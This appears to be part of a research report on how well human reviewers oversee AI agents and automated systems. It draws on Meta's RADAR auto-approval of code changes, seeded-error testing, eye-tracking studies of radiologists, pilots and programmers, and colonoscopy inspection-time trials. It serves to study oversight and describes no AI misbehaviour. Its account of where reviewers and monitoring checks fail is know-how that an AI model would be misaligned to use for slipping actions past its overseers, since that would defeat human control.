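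1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting, and authors or programs that don't qualify.
2. A model trained on past changes predicts how likely the diff is to cause an incident, and the system compares this score with a limit. For code written by people, only the safest 5% qualify by default. For AI programs with a good record, the limit can be as high as the safest 50%.
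3. A language model reads the code and looks for danger signs, such as logic errors or security holes.
4. If the diff passes every check, it can go into Meta's code without a human reviewer. Otherwise, a person reviews it.

Changes written by AI also wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 diffs, and more than 331,000 of them went into Meta's code. Developers reverted these diffs a third as often as others, and they caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. These figures show that a large company can stop asking people about many routine changes without an obvious rise in failures. They don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it selects low-risk changes, which should cause less trouble whoever reviews them.

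People who favor fewer approvals also expect reviewers to use the time they save to examine risky changes more closely. Adams and colleagues don't test this. Meta could check whether Eyeball Time, its measure of how long reviewers look at a diff, rose for the changes that people still reviewed. It could also seed errors among those changes to see whether reviewers catch them.

### Tracking several measures together

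In August 2026, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, proposed combining tests with limits on workload in a report for the Australian government. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend that organisations set a maximum review load for each person, depending on the risk of the actions. To see whether reviewers are coping, organisations would track six measures:

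- how long requests wait in the queue
- approvals per hour
- dwell time
- how often reviewers pass a case to someone else
- how often they override the agent
- how many seeded errors they catch

If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, while people review the serious, irreversible or unfamiliar ones. Reid and colleagues would also leave some other decisions to people to keep them in practice.

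Dwell time, override rate and detection rate are much easier to interpret together than separately. These are some of the possible patterns:

| Dwell time | Override rate | Detection rate | A likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Low | Low | Reviewers click through the prompts |
| Long | Low | Low | Reviewers read but don't recognise the problem, or leave prompts open while doing something else |
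| Long | High | Low | Reviewers are trying, but refuse the wrong actions |
| Short | Low | High | The agent makes few mistakes, and reviewers quickly spot the seeded ones, perhaps because they look fake |

In the first case, the company should probably reduce the number of prompts. In the second, training or a clearer screen might help more. The company could not distinguish the two cases using an override rate alone.

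Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying real past cases. Experts would first decide the right answer with plenty of time, and the company would then see how many errors reviewers catch at their normal workload. This avoids crude fake cases, although a reviewer might remember the real one. Reid and colleagues recommend these measures but don't test whether they improve oversight.

### How much 20 seeded errors can show

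Suppose a reviewer catches 17 of 20 seeded errors. The score is 85%, but with so few tests, luck plays a large part. A common way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, which a method designed to include the true value 95% of the time produces. With *p* as the score, *n* as the number of tests and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson method gives

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

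If a reviewer catches 17 of 20 bad payments (*p* = 0.85, *n* = 20), the interval runs from about 64% to 95%. The reviewer might miss one bad payment in 20 or more than one in three. A colleague who caught 14 of 20 could easily be just as good. Catching 170 of 200 gives the same score but narrows the interval to between 79% and 89%.

Data from airport screeners suggest similar numbers. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill. Each screener needed between 93 and 189 tests, depending on the period, to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. The number rose over the years because average scores approached the maximum, so screeners' scores differed less. For decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and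 colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 tests.

Airport screeners can be tested often because they see so many bags. Those in the study averaged 345 tests every six months. But if seeded errors were added at a rate of 3%, a reviewer who approves 40 payments a day would need about 17 working days to see 20 errors and about eight months to see 200.

Asking for fewer approvals makes reviewers harder to test. If the company cuts the 40 payments a day to three, the same rate produces 20 seeded errors in about 220 working days, or most of a year. To get 20 in a month, the company would have to add about one a day, and a quarter of the payments the reviewer saw would be fake. That might keep the reviewer alert, but the score would no longer reflect how they work when bad payments are rare.

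Pooling results is more practical. If 50 reviewers each see 20 seeded errors and together catch 850 of the 1,000, the interval for the group's catch rate is roughly 83% to 87%, or somewhat wider if reviewers differ a lot in skill. The company would have a useful estimate of how well its approval process works, but would still know little about each reviewer.

### What a test score says about one approval

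Even a perfectly measured detection rate wouldn't show what happened in a particular case. If a reviewer who catches 85% of bad payments approved the fraudulent one, an investigator couldn't tell from that rate whether the reviewer had examined the change request.

Two reviewers can have the same detection rate, yet the investigator should draw quite different conclusions about their approvals. One reviewer might examine every payment with the same care and miss 15% of the bad ones because the forgeries are good. Another might review 80% of payments carefully, catching 95% of the bad ones among them, and rush the other 20%, catching 45%. The second reviewer's detection rate is also 85% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45%), but only about 27% of the frauds this reviewer missed had been reviewed carefully (0.04 ÷ 0.15), compared with all of those the first reviewer missed.

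The main objection to relying on tests alone is that they measure a reviewer or a process, while an investigator or a court usually asks about one decision. A good score makes it less likely that the reviewer was generally careless, and a bad one may show that the employer knew its approval process didn't work. Neither shows whether the reviewer opened the change request on the day of the payment. An interaction log can show that, and a note about a phone call can show more about what the reviewer checked.

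Asking for fewer approvals doesn't remove the need for a record either. Someone still has to decide on the remaining payments, and if the filter works, these are the ones most likely to be fraudulent or expensive. The company also needs a record of the actions the automated check allowed, because no reviewer can explain them later. But a shorter list makes a fuller record more practical. A reviewer with three payments a day can reasonably write a sentence about how they checked each one, which nobody would do for three hundred.

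## Does looking at something mean noticing what is wrong with it?

A company that asks each reviewer for only three approvals a day could feasibly record where reviewers look as well as what they open. In the spacecraft simulation, an eye tracker could have shown whether the five students who opened every reading but accepted a wrong diagnosis had looked at the abnormal reading. Whether people notice a problem they look at is a separate question, which researchers have studied in radiology, aviation and code review.

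### How an eye tracker works

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, used an eye tracker to study how radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays). Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes the tracker as a small camera-based device in front of the screen with two infrared lights. In devices like this, the lights produce reflections on the eye, and software calculates gaze direction from the positions of the reflections and the pupil.

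The eye tracker has to be calibrated for each person. In *iReview*, a master's thesis on code review, Cruz (2022) asked volunteers to look at eight dots in turn. Each dot's location is known, so the software can calculate which eye position corresponds to which point on the screen.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) counts a pause of the eye as a fixation if it lasts more than 200 milliseconds. The rapid jump between two fixations is called a saccade. The study's eye tracker took 60 measurements a second, so the shortest fixation covered about 12. Cruz's tracker, a €260 model made for video games, took 33 a second, or about 7 in a fixation of that length.

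Researchers then divide the screen into areas of interest, such as one function in a program, and add up the fixation time in each. They usually take a long total as a sign that the person spent effort on that area. Short saccades suggest detailed reading, while long ones suggest skimming.

Small measurement errors matter when the areas being looked at are small. For someone sitting 60 centimetres from the screen, an error of one degree moves the recorded gaze point by about a centimetre, or roughly two lines of ordinary text. An eye tracker can therefore detect whether a reviewer looked at the top of an email more reliably than whether they looked at the sender's address.

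### Why people can look without thinking and see without looking

These interpretations depend on the eye-mind assumption, which holds that the eye rests on whatever the mind is processing. Lopez's *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis* (2025) traces it to Just and Carpenter's 1980 theory of reading, which held that there is "no appreciable lag" between looking at something and processing it. But people can stare at a page while thinking about something else, and an eye tracker would record normal-looking fixations for at least some of that time.

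People can also see things they don't look at directly. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) defines the useful field of view as the area around a fixation in which someone can do a particular task. One study found that the most effective field for faint lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, had a radius of 3.5 degrees, or about 3.7 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. In another study, radiologists correctly classified about 70% of chest X-rays shown for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to look around the image.

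The area a person can take in around each fixation depends on the task and on how crowded the image is, so any figure for how much of a screen someone "examined" depends on the radius the analyst assumes. Doubling that radius makes the area around each fixation four times as large. The area is much smaller for reading small text, so a reviewer whose eyes never come near the account number on an invoice almost certainly didn't read it there.

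An eye tracker has a clear advantage over asking people where they looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which volunteers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else might have looked. A reviewer who sincerely reports having looked at the sender's address may therefore be describing what a sensible reviewer would do.

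### How clinicians miss lung nodules

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians who were searching chest X-rays for nodules. As Wu and Wolfe explain, they then sorted the missed nodules by how the clinician had looked at them. The last column applies the same categories to a reviewer who misses a forged sender's address:

| Type of error | What the eyes did | Share of misses | In the payment case |
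|---|---|---|---|
| Search error | Never rested on the nodule | About 30% | The reviewer never looks at the address |
| Recognition error | Rested on it briefly and moved on | About 25% | The reviewer glances at the address but doesn't notice the extra letter |
| Decision error | Rested on it for a long time or returned to it | About 45% | The reviewer studies the address and decides it is genuine |

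The clinicians looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. A company that treated "looked at" as proof of a proper check would be wrong in most such cases.

The categories are still useful because the errors have different remedies. A company could reduce search errors by displaying the sender's address more prominently. That would do little for a reviewer who had studied the address and believed it. That reviewer might need training or a rule to phone the supplier.

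However, researchers infer from viewing time whether an error was one of recognition or decision. A long fixation may mean that the clinician suspected something or that their mind had wandered.

The share of each type of error also varies with the task. In one study of chest X-rays with more than one abnormality, about 35% of misses were recognition errors, 58% were decision errors, and very few were search errors. Search errors may be more common in CT scans, which show the body as a long stack of images. In one CT study, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, although this covered 75% of the nodules. A reviewer checking an agent's long activity log probably also has too much material to look at all of it.

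### A gorilla in the lung and a change in the cockpit

In 2013, Drew and colleagues showed that experts can look at something strange without noticing it. They asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of the final scan. Twenty of the 24 did not notice it.

According to Wu and Wolfe, the radiologists spent an average of almost six seconds looking at the slices with the gorilla and 0.33 seconds looking at the gorilla itself. An average doesn't show that every radiologist looked at it, but Wu and Wolfe conclude that most of these misses were probably recognition errors. The radiologists were looking for small, round, white shapes, and the gorilla did not match. Psychologists call this failure to notice unexpected things inattentional blindness.

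Some radiologists object that gorillas do not occur in lungs, so missing one may be weak evidence that a radiologist would miss a disease. Other experiments have used more realistic cases. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews five radiology studies, some with unexpected findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

People also miss things they have been told to look for if the instruction is broad. In a laboratory task that Wu and Wolfe describe, volunteers searched for three specific images and for anything in three categories, such as animals, hats or fruit. They easily found the specific images but missed over 30% of the items from the categories. Similarly, a reviewer told to check for a changed account number may do better than one told to watch for anything suspicious. The researchers did not track the volunteers' eyes, so they could not tell how many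 of the missed items the volunteers had looked at.

Pilots can look at the right display and still not understand it. An airliner's automation can control the aircraft in several modes, and a small display shows which one is active. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of experienced airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots looked at the basic readings, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode displays, and often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. In other cases they looked at the new mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

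A reviewer could likewise easily read every word of an agent's command to delete old branches from a code repository without realising that one of them contains a colleague's unfinished work. Their gaze would look the same as that of a reviewer who knew about the work and had good reason to approve the command.

### How AI advice changes where radiologists look

In the chest X-ray and gorilla studies, readers often looked at what they missed. When an AI system gives bad advice, people may also look less. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of 10 NHS Breast Screening Programme readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, to see how wrong AI suggestions affected them.

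AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a July 2026 news report, gives results that appear to come from the same study. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median reader's cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also fixated less often and for less time. An interaction log would show that the mammogram was on screen in every case, but gaze data could show that readers examined some cases less closely.

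Total reading time would be harder to interpret. Readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. A shorter time could mean that a reader relied on the absence of prompts, or that there was less to check.

Yet looking at less of an image doesn't always lead to worse results. HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* (2025) reports on a study by Gommers and colleagues of 12 radiologists from 10 institutions, with four to 32 years of experience. With AI support, the radiologists looked longer at the areas that contained lesions, looked at less of the breast overall, and were more accurate. The AI seems to have directed their attention to the right places.

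Coverage can also increase. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small study of chest X-rays, found that marks from a computer aid led radiologists to look at the lesion sooner and for longer. With the marks, the radiologists also took longer overall and covered more of the lungs. A company that judged reviewers by coverage alone would have preferred this behaviour, although less coverage went with better accuracy in the study by Gommers and colleagues.

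Experienced radiologists tend to look at less of an image than beginners, because they know which parts matter. Wu and Wolfe therefore argue that it would be foolish to make radiologists look directly at every part of an image. A rule that reviewers must look at every page of a supplier's contract would be foolish for the same reason.

### What programmers look at

Khojah and colleagues tested whether programmers read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of an invented AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a section with the label, and others saw the same section without it.

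The participants looked longer at labelled code. The difference was negligible for sections that took little time to review, but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex section of 25 lines. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. However, the length of their saccades didn't change, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that the participants spent more time on the code without inspecting it in more detail.

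Saccade length is only an indirect measure of thoroughness. A programmer who stops at one line to work out what happens when a value is missing is reviewing the code more thoroughly, but may not make shorter eye jumps. The editor also highlighted the labelled sections, which may have drawn people's eyes regardless of who they thought had written the code.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files, but they did not score how many each person found, which would have shown whether the extra time helped. They also told participants that their performance would not be assessed. Their results show that a label can change how long people look, but not whether the label helps them notice mistakes.

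In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how well 28 people, most of them students, found and repaired errors in code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. A randomly chosen half knew where the code came from. They searched the code more and repaired it better than the others, but reported a higher mental workload. Knowing the source probably improved their work, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra searching was the reason.

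Lopez used gaze recordings of 30 students debugging Java programs to compare those who succeeded with those who failed. A statistical test found a significant difference in gaze between the groups in two of the three exercises, although maps of where they looked seemed much alike for right and wrong answers. Lopez suggests that students may look near the faulty line and still pick the wrong one.

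Lopez divided the screen into 400 squares, and the published results suggest that the test compared the number of fixations per square without matching the squares by position. If so, it could have missed the difference between two groups that looked at completely different lines. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against the eye-mind assumption.

### Can gaze and heartbeat predict a good review?

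The best evidence that body signals can reveal the quality of a review comes from iReview, a tool that researchers at the University of Coimbra in Portugal developed. In *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension*, Hijazi, Duraes and colleagues (2023) combined several kinds of data:

- where the reviewer looked, and how often they returned to each region of the code
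- changes in pupil size and in the time between heartbeats, which can reflect mental effort
- the time spent, the complexity of the code and the reviewer's experience

A machine learning model used these data to predict review quality with 87.77% accuracy. Its predictions correlated with reviewers' actual performance at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the model worked as well in ordinary offices, companies could identify many poor reviews before the missed errors caused trouble.

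Madeira (2022), one of the researchers, explains in the presentation *iReview* that the tool counts a region of code as well reviewed only if the reviewer found all the bugs in it. This standard is more useful than asking whether the reviewer seemed careful. But it covers only bug-finding, and researchers need code whose bugs they already know to train or check the model.

The accuracy figure also doesn't show how much the eye tracker contributed. Inexperienced people presumably miss more bugs in complicated code, so a model could make some good predictions from experience and complexity alone. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's accuracy with and without the gaze data.

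Cruz tested a version with cheaper devices, the video game eye tracker and a wristband, on only five volunteers. All were men, and most were researchers from the same centre as Cruz. They reviewed three short programs that contained 13 bugs in total, and each volunteer found only two or three. The best model classified regions of code as well or badly reviewed with 82% accuracy, plus or minus 13 percentage points.

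That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the volunteers together found only 13 of a possible 65 bugs (20%). A program that labelled every region containing a bug "badly reviewed" would probably have been right most of the time, without any data about the reviewer.

Cruz also stopped using a stricter test of the model, called leave-one-out, because the model's precision fell. The replacement split the data into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating the parts. With only five volunteers, data from the same person could easily have ended up in both the training and the test parts. The model might then have learned to recognise individuals as well as good reviews.

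Individual results from the thesis show that viewing time can be ambiguous. One inexperienced volunteer spent twice the average time on a region without bugs and marked four pieces of correct code as faulty. Another spent the most time on the programs overall and found three bugs, as many as the best expert.

A reviewer who keeps returning to the same code may be checking it carefully or may not understand it. *NRevisit* (2025) proposes counting these returns to estimate how difficult a particular programmer finds the code.

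Some useful signals don't measure where people look. *Analysis of review quality by using gaze data during document review* studied people who searched software requirements for defects, and found that their blink rate predicted detection accuracy better than other gaze measures. A manager might use blink rate to notice that a reviewer needs a break, but an investigator couldn't use it to determine whether the reviewer saw a particular email address.

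iReview's published tests also did not show that it works in everyday reviews. The volunteers in Cruz's thesis worked in a controlled setting on programs chosen for the experiment, and Cruz lists a trial in real working conditions as future work. The thesis describes a study by Fritz and colleagues in which ten developers wore body sensors while working on the same project. The readings helped identify code that later had quality problems, but the developers were changing code, not reviewing it, and the sensors did not track their eyes.

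### What gaze data would add to an interaction log

Suppose an interaction log shows that the reviewer of the supplier payment had the change request open for 12 seconds. Gaze data, unlike the logged dwell time, could show whether they spent those seconds looking at the sender's address or the polite introduction. If the tracker was working properly and the reviewer never looked near the address, the company would have good evidence that they did not read it on that screen.

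Gaze could also show that a reviewer compared two documents displayed side by side, whereas an interaction log would show only that both were open. In the study by Khojah and colleagues, some participants checked whether the labelled code did what the prompt specified, and their eyes moved back and forth between the two. Similar movements between the new account number and the payment history would suggest that the reviewer was comparing them.

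Even this would not show that the reviewer noticed a difference or understood why it mattered. If they looked at both account numbers several times and approved the payment, they may have made a decision error, or they may have known that the supplier had changed banks.

Some companies might prefer to use gaze to warn reviewers during the review. The software could alert reviewers when they have not looked at the sender's address, or when they have looked at it for a long time without raising a concern. Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists benefited when Kundel and colleagues showed them places they had looked at for a long time. In other experiments, however, showing people where they had looked did not help them search.

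More modestly, the company could test the approval screen with a small group of volunteers, mixing forged change requests with ordinary ones and tracking where the volunteers look as they decide. If most of those who missed the forgery never looked at the sender's address, the company should redesign the screen. If most looked at it and still approved, a more prominent address probably wouldn't help, and the company could test a different measure, such as a mandatory call to the supplier. This test wouldn't require tracking every employee's eyes, which would raise legal questions about biometric monitoring.

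## Do longer or more complete inspections catch more errors?

Suppose a company tests its payment approvals with seeded errors and finds that the reviewers who spend longest on each payment catch the most forgeries. A manager might respond by setting a minimum time for every approval, or by making reviewers open every document before they can approve. The test alone justifies neither rule, because it doesn't separate three possibilities:

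- Careful reviewers tend to take longer.
- A reviewer who has to take longer catches more errors.
- A reviewer who has to look at more of the evidence catches more errors.

If the statement about careful reviewers is the only true one, viewing times can help the company see who is careful, but requiring a minimum time would achieve nothing. Much of the best evidence comes from studies of doctors who examine the bowel and stomach with a camera.

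### Slower doctors find more growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while pulling the camera out. This phase is called withdrawal. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (2006) compared 12 experienced specialists in one practice, using 2,053 screening examinations. When there was nothing to remove, their withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Doctors who averaged at least six minutes found growths in 28.3% of their patients and advanced growths in 6.4%, compared with 11.8% and 2.6% for faster doctors.

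*Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (Khader, Artoul and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in 31,780 colonoscopies from seven Israeli clinics. Doctors found adenomas in 9.3% of examinations when withdrawal took under six minutes and in 37.6% when it took over ten. But removing a growth takes time, so finding one lengthens the examination. This reverse causation can easily exaggerate the benefit of a longer inspection.

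To avoid this problem, Khader and colleagues measured each doctor's speed only in examinations that found nothing, and compared it with how often that doctor found adenomas across all patients. Among 107 doctors, the fastest quarter found adenomas in 14.6% of examinations and the slowest quarter in 23.6%. Most of the difference was between the fastest quarter and the next, and the gains levelled off at around seven minutes.

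An approval log has the same problem. A reviewer who notices an odd sender address will probably spend several more minutes searching old emails, so the review will be long because the reviewer caught something. The company could copy the colonoscopy method by measuring each reviewer's usual time on payments they approve without comment, then comparing those times with the reviewers' detection rates on seeded errors.

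The Israeli data also contained a recording fault. The software timed withdrawal from the moment the camera reached the far end of the bowel. In 2,173 examinations it had not confirmed that moment, and it usually counted almost the whole procedure as withdrawal. The median withdrawal time was 12.25 minutes in these examinations and 6.62 minutes in the rest, although total procedure time was the same. The longer recorded times were therefore not evidence that the doctors had inspected more thoroughly.

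Longer inspections are also associated with better results for patients. In an analysis of 76,810 screening colonoscopies by 51 doctors in Minnesota, summarised in NEJM Clinician, longer withdrawal times were associated with fewer interval cancers, which appear after a screening that found none. None of this shows that a fast doctor would find more by slowing down, because slower doctors may also be better at cleaning the bowel or looking behind its folds.

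### What happened when doctors had to slow down

One hospital asked all 42 of its colonoscopy doctors to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the scope. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2008) followed the policy over 23,910 examinations. In examinations where the doctor had nothing to treat, compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%. The doctors initially found 0.48 polyps (growths of any kind on the lining) per examination, and this number did not rise significantly, either overall or for small, medium or large polyps.

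About two thirds of these examinations already met the target, so the policy had limited room to help. There was also no comparison group, so something else could have hidden a small benefit. Still, a company with the same results would see its compliance figures rise to nearly perfect while its reviewers caught no more errors than before.

The practice from the 2006 study had more success. It set a minimum of eight minutes and introduced dedicated inspection techniques. According to NEJM Clinician, the target was two minutes for each segment of the bowel, so a doctor could not meet it by rushing through most of the bowel and lingering at the end. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008) reports that the share of patients found to have growths rose from 23.5% to 34.7%. Under the new rules, doctors who averaged at least eight minutes found growths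 in 37.8% of patients, while those who averaged less found them in 23.3%, almost exactly the practice's old rate. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from doctors who slowed down, but the new inspection techniques could account for some or all of it.

Randomised trials can separate time from skill, because the same doctors examine some patients quickly and others slowly. NEJM Clinician describes one in which four highly skilled doctors examined 200 patients. They withdrew the camera in either three or six minutes, then inspected the bowel again for six minutes to see what they had missed. They missed 48% of adenomas when the first withdrawal took three minutes and 23% when it took six.

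A larger trial, *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2022), randomly assigned 1,027 patients to a six-minute or nine-minute withdrawal, and the doctors used a timer to adjust their speed. They found adenomas in 27.1% of patients at six minutes and 36.6% at nine. The gain was clearest among less experienced doctors, whose detection rate was 23.5% at six minutes and 36.8% at nine.

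So making doctors take longer can improve detection. The trials may have succeeded where the seven-minute policy failed because their doctors adjusted their pace to a set time for a particular patient and knew that researchers were studying what they found. The hospital's doctors had a target for the total, which many already met. Since 2024, US guidelines have also recommended longer inspections, averaging at least eight minutes when there is nothing to remove. Only 20 of the 107 doctors whom Khader and colleagues compared reached that average.

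### Why extra minutes help less and less

A simple model from search theory describes what extra time can achieve. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies it to people who check the work of AI systems. If a draft contains an error, *t* is the time spent searching and *κ* is the average time it takes to find the error, then

chance of finding the error = 1 − e^(−*t*/*κ*)

In this model, a doctor finds the same share of the remaining adenomas in each further minute. If 48% of adenomas are still undiscovered after three minutes, 48% of those, or 23% of the total, should be undiscovered after six. The trial with four doctors also found exactly 23%. The match could be a coincidence, and the second inspection presumably missed some adenomas too, but the calculation illustrates the diminishing returns. The doctor would find 52% of adenomas in the first three minutes, 25% in the next three,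 and only 12% in another three.

The formula assumes that the person keeps searching where the error could be. A rule can control how long a review lasts, but it can't ensure that the person searches this way.

Suppose half of a company's reviewers are careful, take 60 seconds and catch 80% of forged payments. The other half are hasty, take 20 seconds and catch 30%. The company introduces a minimum of 60 seconds:

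| | Careful reviewers | Hasty reviewers | Average caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 seconds, catch 80% | 20 seconds, catch 30% | 55% |
| Minimum time, and hasty reviewers just wait | 60 seconds, catch 80% | 60 seconds, catch 30% | 55% |
| Minimum time, and hasty reviewers keep checking | 60 seconds, catch 80% | 60 seconds, catch 50% | 65% |

Before the 60-second rule, viewing time identifies the hasty reviewers perfectly. Afterwards, everyone takes 60 seconds, so the log looks the same whether or not the rule worked. If the hasty reviewers just wait, the company gains nothing and loses a useful warning sign. Some may reread the same invoice because they don't know what else to check, without meaning to deceive anyone.

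Doctors, too, can carry out very different inspections in the same number of minutes. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review of AI-assisted colonoscopy, says that strong performers find many adenomas in a short time, while weak ones need 11 to 14 minutes. Some of the recorded time also contributes almost nothing to the inspection. *Development of a convolutional neural network-based AI-assisted multi-task colonoscopy withdrawal quality control* notes that the clock keeps running while the doctor rinses the bowel or the picture is dark or blurred.

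### Measuring what the doctor could see

*Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) describes newer software that counts only the time during which the camera had a clear, well-lit view of the lining. Doctors found adenomas in 36.45% of examinations with at least 90 seconds of clear view and in 19.94% of those with less. Ninety seconds is only a quarter of a six-minute withdrawal, which suggests that much of a withdrawal can pass without a clear view.

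Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Colorectal mucosal exposure area assessment using artificial intelligence*, measured how much of the bowel lining was visible during colonoscopy. Their software calculated the share of each video frame that showed clearly exposed lining, then added up the shares. For example, 4,000 frames that were each half clear would total 2,000. In 510 patients, doctors found adenomas in 53.7% of examinations that reached 2,000 and 14.2% of those that did not.

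This difference is much larger than most studies of withdrawal time report, but the measure depends on time as well as coverage. If the camera stays on one clean patch of bowel, the software counts that patch again in every frame. A doctor who finds a polyp may look at it for a while before removing it, which raises the total. Li and colleagues observed ordinary examinations and did not assign doctors to show more of the lining, so their results can't establish that showing more would help doctors find more adenomas.

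To see why coverage could matter more than time, it helps to split detection into two parts:

chance of catching an error = chance of looking at the item that exposes it × chance of recognising the error there

Spending longer on an item mainly improves a reviewer's chance of recognising an error in that item. If a forged payment can be detected only from the change request, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on the invoice but never opens the request cannot detect it.

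### Showing doctors which parts of the stomach they missed

Researchers have tested whether software can increase coverage in gastroscopy, the examination of the stomach with a camera. The stomach's folds and curves make some parts hard to see. Doctors often document their coverage with photographs. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Endoscopic Diagnosis of Gastric Cancer* reports that European guidelines recommend at least ten pictures of the main areas, while a Japanese screening protocol requires 22. Doctors still miss areas, partly because many don't follow the protocols.

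WISENSE, a system from China, recognises the part of the stomach on screen and tracks in real time which parts the doctor has not yet seen, known as blind spots. Its developers trained it on 34,513 images, and it detected blind spots in videos of real examinations with 90.4% accuracy, according to *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve the Quality Control of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*. *Endoscopic diagnosis and treatment in gastric cancer* describes a randomised trial with 324 patients in which the average share of blind spots was 5.86% with WISENSE and 22.46% without it.

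Its successor, ENDOANGEL, had a smaller effect in a trial at several hospitals. *Current Status of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Systems for Gastric Cancer* gives blind-spot rates of 5.35% with the system and 9.82% without it. Doctors without the system already saw about 90% of the stomach, which left less room for improvement. Examinations with ENDOANGEL took 23% longer (5.40 minutes instead of 4.38). If the doctors had found more cancers, it would have been hard to tell whether the wider coverage or the extra minute was the reason.

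These trials show that software can make people inspect more completely, which is encouraging for designers of approval screens. But the blind-spot rate measures what the software prompts doctors to improve, and a lower rate doesn't prove that they found more disease. ENDOANGEL recognised all five stomach cancers in its trial, but this reflects the software's diagnoses and doesn't show whether the doctors would have missed those cancers without it.

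There is good reason to expect more complete inspections to catch more errors. *World Endoscopy Organization Position Statements for Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Diagnosis* cites reports that doctors miss between 5% and 26% of stomach lesions, and recommends developing systems that reduce blind spots. The size of the benefit depends on what the unseen areas contain. In the CT study where radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue, that part held 75% of the nodules, so searching the rest could have exposed at most the remaining 25%.

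### Which file comes first in a code review

An experiment with programmers suggests that the order of the evidence can affect what people catch. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files. The first and last files each contained a defect. In one, the program gave no discount to a group of customers who should have received 10%. In the other, a missing "break" instruction made the program charge too much for shipping to the UK. The researchers randomly decided which of the two files came first:

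| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" instruction | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference is statistically significant for the missing discount but could easily be chance for the "break" instruction. On average, the first file was visible for 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. The total length of a person's review did not predict whether they found either defect, so where reviewers spent their time may have mattered more than how much they spent. However, the researchers had excluded people who finished in under ten minutes without leaving a remark, and including them might have revealed a link between total time and detection.

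Afterwards, 73% of participants said that position had not influenced whether they found the missing discount, and 76% said the same of the "break" instruction. Fregnan and colleagues see a mismatch between what developers believe and what affects their reviews. But most of those who denied an influence may have been right about themselves, because the 25-point difference for the missing discount could arise if position changed the result for only a quarter of the participants. No participant could know what they would have found with the files in the other order, so a company that wants to know whether its screen layout matters should test it instead of asking reviewers.

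In ordinary work, reviewers also seem to pay less attention to later files. Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 software projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for factors such as the number of added lines. Code review tools usually sort files alphabetically, so a dangerous change can end up last because of its file's name. An approval screen for supplier payments could put the change request first whenever an account number is new.

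### What "review time" measured at Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Google's Chromium OS with 374 that missed one. Longer reviews were more likely to have caught the defect, with an odds ratio of 1.01 for each additional unit of time.

This is weak evidence that slow, careful reading helps, because "review time" here means the time from the start of the review until the developers merged or abandoned the change, including nights, weekends and days when nobody looked at the code. Reverse causation is also likely, because a reviewer who spots a security defect usually asks for a correction, and the review then stays open until the author makes it.

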